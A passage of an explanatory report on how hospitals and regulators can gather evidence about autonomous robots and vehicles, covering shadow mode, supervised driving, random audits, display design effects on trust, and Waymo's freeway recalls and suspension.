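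### Risks to people who never agreed

When the robot offers to make a delivery alone, the worker can refuse, but the patient whose blood it is carrying usually can't and may not know that the delivery is also a test. The test can put that patient at risk for the benefit of the hospital and later patients.

The strength of this objection depends on what the robot would do for the patient. If the robot succeeds 95% of the time and the worker 85%, an honest demonstration lowers the patient's risk compared with continued steering by the worker. But someone has to know those figures beforehand. If the hospital is sending the robot partly to find out how good it is, the patient is part of an experiment. Using harmless loads avoids this, but if success with easy jobs doesn't persuade operators, the hospital may learn that the robot deserves trust without convincing the person who decides whether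 to rely on it.

A staged failure is harder to defend because it doesn't benefit the people subjected to it. The hospital can use empty boxes and tell staff in advance that it will run occasional tests, without saying when. Workers can agree to this in general, as they do to fire drills, and the tests still work.

Webb and Hunt recommend that, before a mission, teams make a plan that states which tasks the robot may do alone, what would change how much autonomy it has, and who is morally and legally responsible for its actions. When a decision involves a conflict of values, such as whether to continue the task or help someone nearby, the robot should pass the decision to a person. Two participants in Li and Zhang's rescue game wanted a similar safeguard, saying that people should still be able to override the robots or stop using them.

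## Getting evidence without handing over control

A competence demonstration gives the robot control of a real delivery, so a failure can harm a patient. Hospitals can also learn about a robot while a person drives it or stands ready to stop it. They can check its finished work too, without relying on what the operator happened to notice. But each method measures something slightly different from how often the robot would succeed alone, which is what the hospital wants to know.

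### Showing the operator what the robot would have done

The simplest method is the display mentioned earlier, which shows the worker the route the robot would have taken while she steers.

In Gao and Lee's model, even a poor display helps a lot. In the earlier example with their settings, an operator who couldn't see a repaired machine took 90 steps to return to it. With a display that conveys the machine's performance only as clearly as the meaningless noise did in their juice plant (b₁ = 10), the operator returns after 19 steps. An operator who doubted the machine from the start, and would otherwise hardly ever have gone back, also returns after 19 steps, because first opinions stop mattering once new evidence arrives.

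This calculation assumes that the display shows everything relevant and that people's beliefs become more accurate. In Rittenberg and colleagues' study, participants saw their aid's recommendation on every trial, yet trusted it less as it improved. A worker who is sure she knows the best way to Ward 6 may likewise count every route that differs from hers as the robot's mistake.

A display can also influence the operator's choices. If she sees the robot's route before picking her own, she may follow it, and their routes will match more often than if she had chosen independently. Showing the robot's route only after she has chosen avoids this.

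### Running the robot in the background

The hospital could instead run the robot in shadow mode, recording its proposals without showing them to anyone. This makes the comparison fair, but the worker's trust won't change until someone tells her the results.

Suppose the robot's proposals match the worker's choices in 95 of 100 deliveries. The robot's success rate is still unknown, because the worker and the robot may both be wrong when they agree, and nobody carried out the five proposals that differed.

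The results of her deliveries narrow the range somewhat. Say she completed 90 of the 100, including 87 of the 95 where they agreed and 3 of the 5 where they differed. If the robot would have had the same results as she did on the 95, it would have completed between 87 and 92 in total. It could therefore be slightly worse or slightly better than she is, and only the five disagreements can show which. An experienced porter could review those five, but would be judging plans rather than actual deliveries.

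Even the range of 87 to 92 holds only if the robot can carry out its plans. If it would have got stuck in half the lifts, its true rate could be far lower.

Running the robot in the background also hides the consequences of its mistakes. When the robot proposes a wrong turn, the worker stays on the correct route, and the robot makes its next proposal from a place it might never have reached on its own. Suppose a delivery takes twenty independent decisions and the robot has a 99% chance of matching the worker on each. About 18% of deliveries would contain at least one disagreement, and nobody would learn how well the robot recovers in those cases.

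Recovery matters because one error can lead to another. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) examined recorded sessions of AI coding agents and found that they could predict errors better by taking earlier ones into account. The analysis was exploratory, and the test sessions contained only 52 errors. A robot running in the background can't produce such a chain of errors, because someone else's driving interrupts the chain at every step.

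### Simulation and supervised driving

In a simulation, the robot's mistakes do affect what happens next. Engineers can send it down a thousand corridors with a blocked fire door without endangering anyone, which makes simulation the best of these methods for rare and dangerous situations. But a simulation contains only what the engineers thought to include. If they replay recorded deliveries, for example, a nurse who stepped aside for the worker's robot will step aside at the same place and time even if the simulated robot comes from the other direction.

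The hospital can check a simulator against real deliveries. If the simulator predicts a 95% success rate on a route where the robot actually managed 85%, its other predictions deserve little confidence. A good match is reassuring for similar routes, but not for situations the robot has never encountered.

Supervised driving, in which the robot drives and a person watches with a hand on the stop button, gives real results. But whenever the supervisor steps in, nobody finds out what the robot would have done next. Suppose that out of 100 supervised deliveries the robot completes 85 and fails 5, and the supervisor takes over the other 10. Alone, the robot would have completed between 85 and 95.

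A more nervous supervisor might take over 25 of the same robot's 100 deliveries, leaving it to complete 73 and fail 2. If the hospital counts every takeover as a failure, the robot's score drops from 85% to 73% only because its supervisor trusts it less. Low trust would again produce the evidence that justifies it. The hospital can avoid this by reporting takeovers separately and reviewing a sample of them to see which were necessary.

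Regulators collect this kind of evidence about self-driving cars. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) explains that the department publishes a yearly report on test miles and on the times a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. Companies logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. According to the California Assembly, nearly half were driverless. A human was ready to take over during the rest, and the number of takeovers in those miles reflects the drivers' caution as well as the cars' ability.

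### Auditing a random sample

High-trust lock-in needs a different remedy, an audit. Someone other than the operator checks whether a delivery arrived, for instance by phoning the ward. The hospital should pick the deliveries at random, since the ones people complain about aren't typical. The auditor also needs information from outside the robot's own log. The Royal Majesty's officers checked their position every hour, but they used figures from the same faulty receiver.

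Suppose 2% of deliveries fail and the hospital audits 10%. The chance that a given delivery fails and gets audited is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, so the auditor catches a first failure after 1/0.002 = 500 deliveries on average. At twenty deliveries a shift, that takes 25 shifts. There is about a 14% chance that the auditor will have caught nothing after 1,000 deliveries.

By the time the auditor catches one failure, it has missed an average of nine others. This average depends only on the share of deliveries audited, so it is the same for any robot, though a worse robot reaches it sooner. Auditing half the deliveries would cut it to one. The hospital needs to check every delivery where a single missed failure could kill someone.

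Audits expose a bad robot much faster than they can precisely measure a good robot's failure rate. For the robot that succeeded 70% of the time but was perceived as 94% reliable, audits would catch the first failure after about 33 deliveries. After 1,000 deliveries, the hospital would have 100 audits and could estimate the robot's success rate to within about nine percentage points, easily close enough to show that 94% was wrong. By contrast, estimating a 2% failure rate to within one point would take about 750 audits, or 7,500 deliveries.

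This calculation assumes failures are independent. If they come in runs of five, perhaps because a lift is out of order all morning, the average wait before an auditor catches one rises from 500 deliveries to about 610. But an auditor who catches one failure can find the rest of the run by checking the deliveries around it.

A delay in finding failures also affects how closely someone should watch the robot. Yan and colleagues model a supervisor who decides when to take control from an AI agent and when to give it back, assuming that errors are detected promptly. They note that if detection is slow, errors can pile up before the supervisor reacts, which may make continuous supervision more worthwhile.

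Audits do little for a robot in the disuse trap because it makes no deliveries alone. The hospital could choose one delivery in twenty at random and send the robot on it, regardless of what the worker thinks. This would give an unbiased estimate of the robot's success rate, but it would mean handing over control for those deliveries and accepting the risks.

### When more information lowers trust

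All these methods assume that people will use the evidence well. Gao and Lee tested something close to this in *Effect of Shared Information on Trust and Reliance*, where 24 engineering students forecast demand for a product over 75 trials. In each trial, a student made a first forecast, chose one of two computer models, saw only that model's forecast, and then made a final forecast. One model used outside factors that influence demand, and the other used past demand. Each did better in some stretches of the experiment, but they were equally reliable overall.

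After each trial, half the students also saw the forecast of the model that "another user" had chosen. This user was actually a program that alternated between the two models, so these students regularly learned how the model they had not chosen was doing. A hospital display that reports on an unused robot would serve the same purpose.

The extra information did not significantly improve students' choice of model. Across both groups, they picked the better one about 65% of the time. The information also did not change how much they trusted the models or how accurate their final forecasts were. But it made their choice depend about twice as strongly on which model they trusted more. It also made them follow the chosen model's forecast less closely, mainly in the first half of the experiment, when demand was changing sharply.

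Following the models less was a mistake, because the students were already relying on them too little. Their first forecasts were 77% accurate on average and their final ones 86%, but they would have reached 95% if they had always adopted the better model's forecast.

Gao and Lee explain the result partly by which forecasts the students saw. Students usually picked the better model, so when the two choices differed, the shared forecast more often came from the worse one. Students said afterwards that these bad forecasts made them realise how wrong the models could be, even though they had also seen good ones. Gao and Lee suggest that sharing information may help where people trust automation too much, but not where they trust it too little.

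The second half of that suggestion has better support than the first. The students underused the models, and there was no comparable group who followed the models too closely, so the experiment shows only what can happen when trust is too low. Even that finding rests on one interaction between several conditions in a small sample. The first half is still plausible, because someone who overrates a machine needs to see its failures, and a display could draw attention to them.

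The same display can make someone who underrates a machine use it even less. Suppose the hospital shows a distrustful worker the result of every delivery a robot makes for a colleague. The robot succeeds 90% of the time, and each success moves her trust a twentieth of the way to 1. If each failure moved it a twentieth of the way to 0, her trust would settle around 0.9. But if each failure moves it eight-twentieths of the way, her trust will average only about 0.53, below the switching threshold of 0.6. It may rise above the threshold after a run of successes, but the next failure will bring it down again.

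For this robot, average trust stays below the threshold even with full information if a failure counts more than six times as much as a success. For a robot that succeeds 95% of the time, that limit rises to nearly thirteen times. If her colleague mentions only the failures, her trust can only fall, however good the robot is.

How the hospital presents the evidence may therefore matter as much as how much it collects. Gao and Lee recommend giving context, so that a single bad result doesn't start a cycle of falling trust and reliance. A screen could show that the robot completed 36 of its last 40 deliveries, next to the worker's own figure for similar deliveries. If she completed 33, the comparison would give her a reason to reconsider, which a list of the robot's four failures would not.

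### Waymo's freeway service

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has twice had to show that its cars were fit to return to a kind of driving they had stopped doing. Before it began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, it had logged millions of freeway miles with employees and guests, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road-safety regulator, describes six occasions in April when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. The software failed to recognise the construction zones or prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day until it could find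 and fix the causes.

During the pause, Waymo's safety board asked for more information about how the cars behaved around construction zones, and on 8 June it decided on a recall. From 16 June, the company installed software that recognised the zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. The report describes these changes but gives no test results, so it doesn't show how much evidence Waymo had that they worked.

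Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, but passengers had to wait longer. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported their return on 29 July, and Newsradio WOOD's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) named the cities as Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

The return then provided evidence that was missing during the pause. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) notes that the last three came after another software update. Nobody was hurt in any of the eleven incidents.

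On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). California will keep its restrictions until Waymo can show that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

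Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) confirms that the rides were still suspended on 30 November. Rivers reported the same day that Waymo had recalled 4,488 vehicles and had no remedy yet for the closed lanes.

Calling this a possible disuse trap is this report's interpretation. Neither Waymo nor the regulators describe it that way, and nobody has measured how much anyone trusted the cars. It resembles a disuse trap because large-scale driverless driving revealed the problem in the autumn and would also be the most direct way to show that the problem had gone. Waymo's cars still give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, but those rides reveal little about coned-off freeway lanes.

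The specialists' test drives can provide some of the missing evidence. The whole driverless fleet had eleven incidents in 40 days, or about one every four days. If the specialists cover a twentieth of the distance that the driverless cars did, and the software hasn't improved, they would meet such an incident only once every 73 days on average and have about a two-in-three chance of a month without one. Ordinary test driving could therefore suggest too soon that the software has improved. But specialists can seek out closures, and they can count it as a mistake when a car heads between the cones, even if the supervisor stops it.

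So far, the case looks more like justified non-use than a trap, because the cars kept entering closed lanes after Waymo had changed the software to prevent it. A separate NHTSA inquiry gives another reason not to assume a fix has worked. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the agency is examining whether an update stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, and most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed that update.

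The suspension would become a disuse trap if the cars improved enough and the regulator had no way of finding out. Waymo can provide evidence during the ban if California accepts supervised miles and staged closures as proof. But if California would accept only a clean record of driverless freeway driving, the ban would prevent Waymo from producing one.
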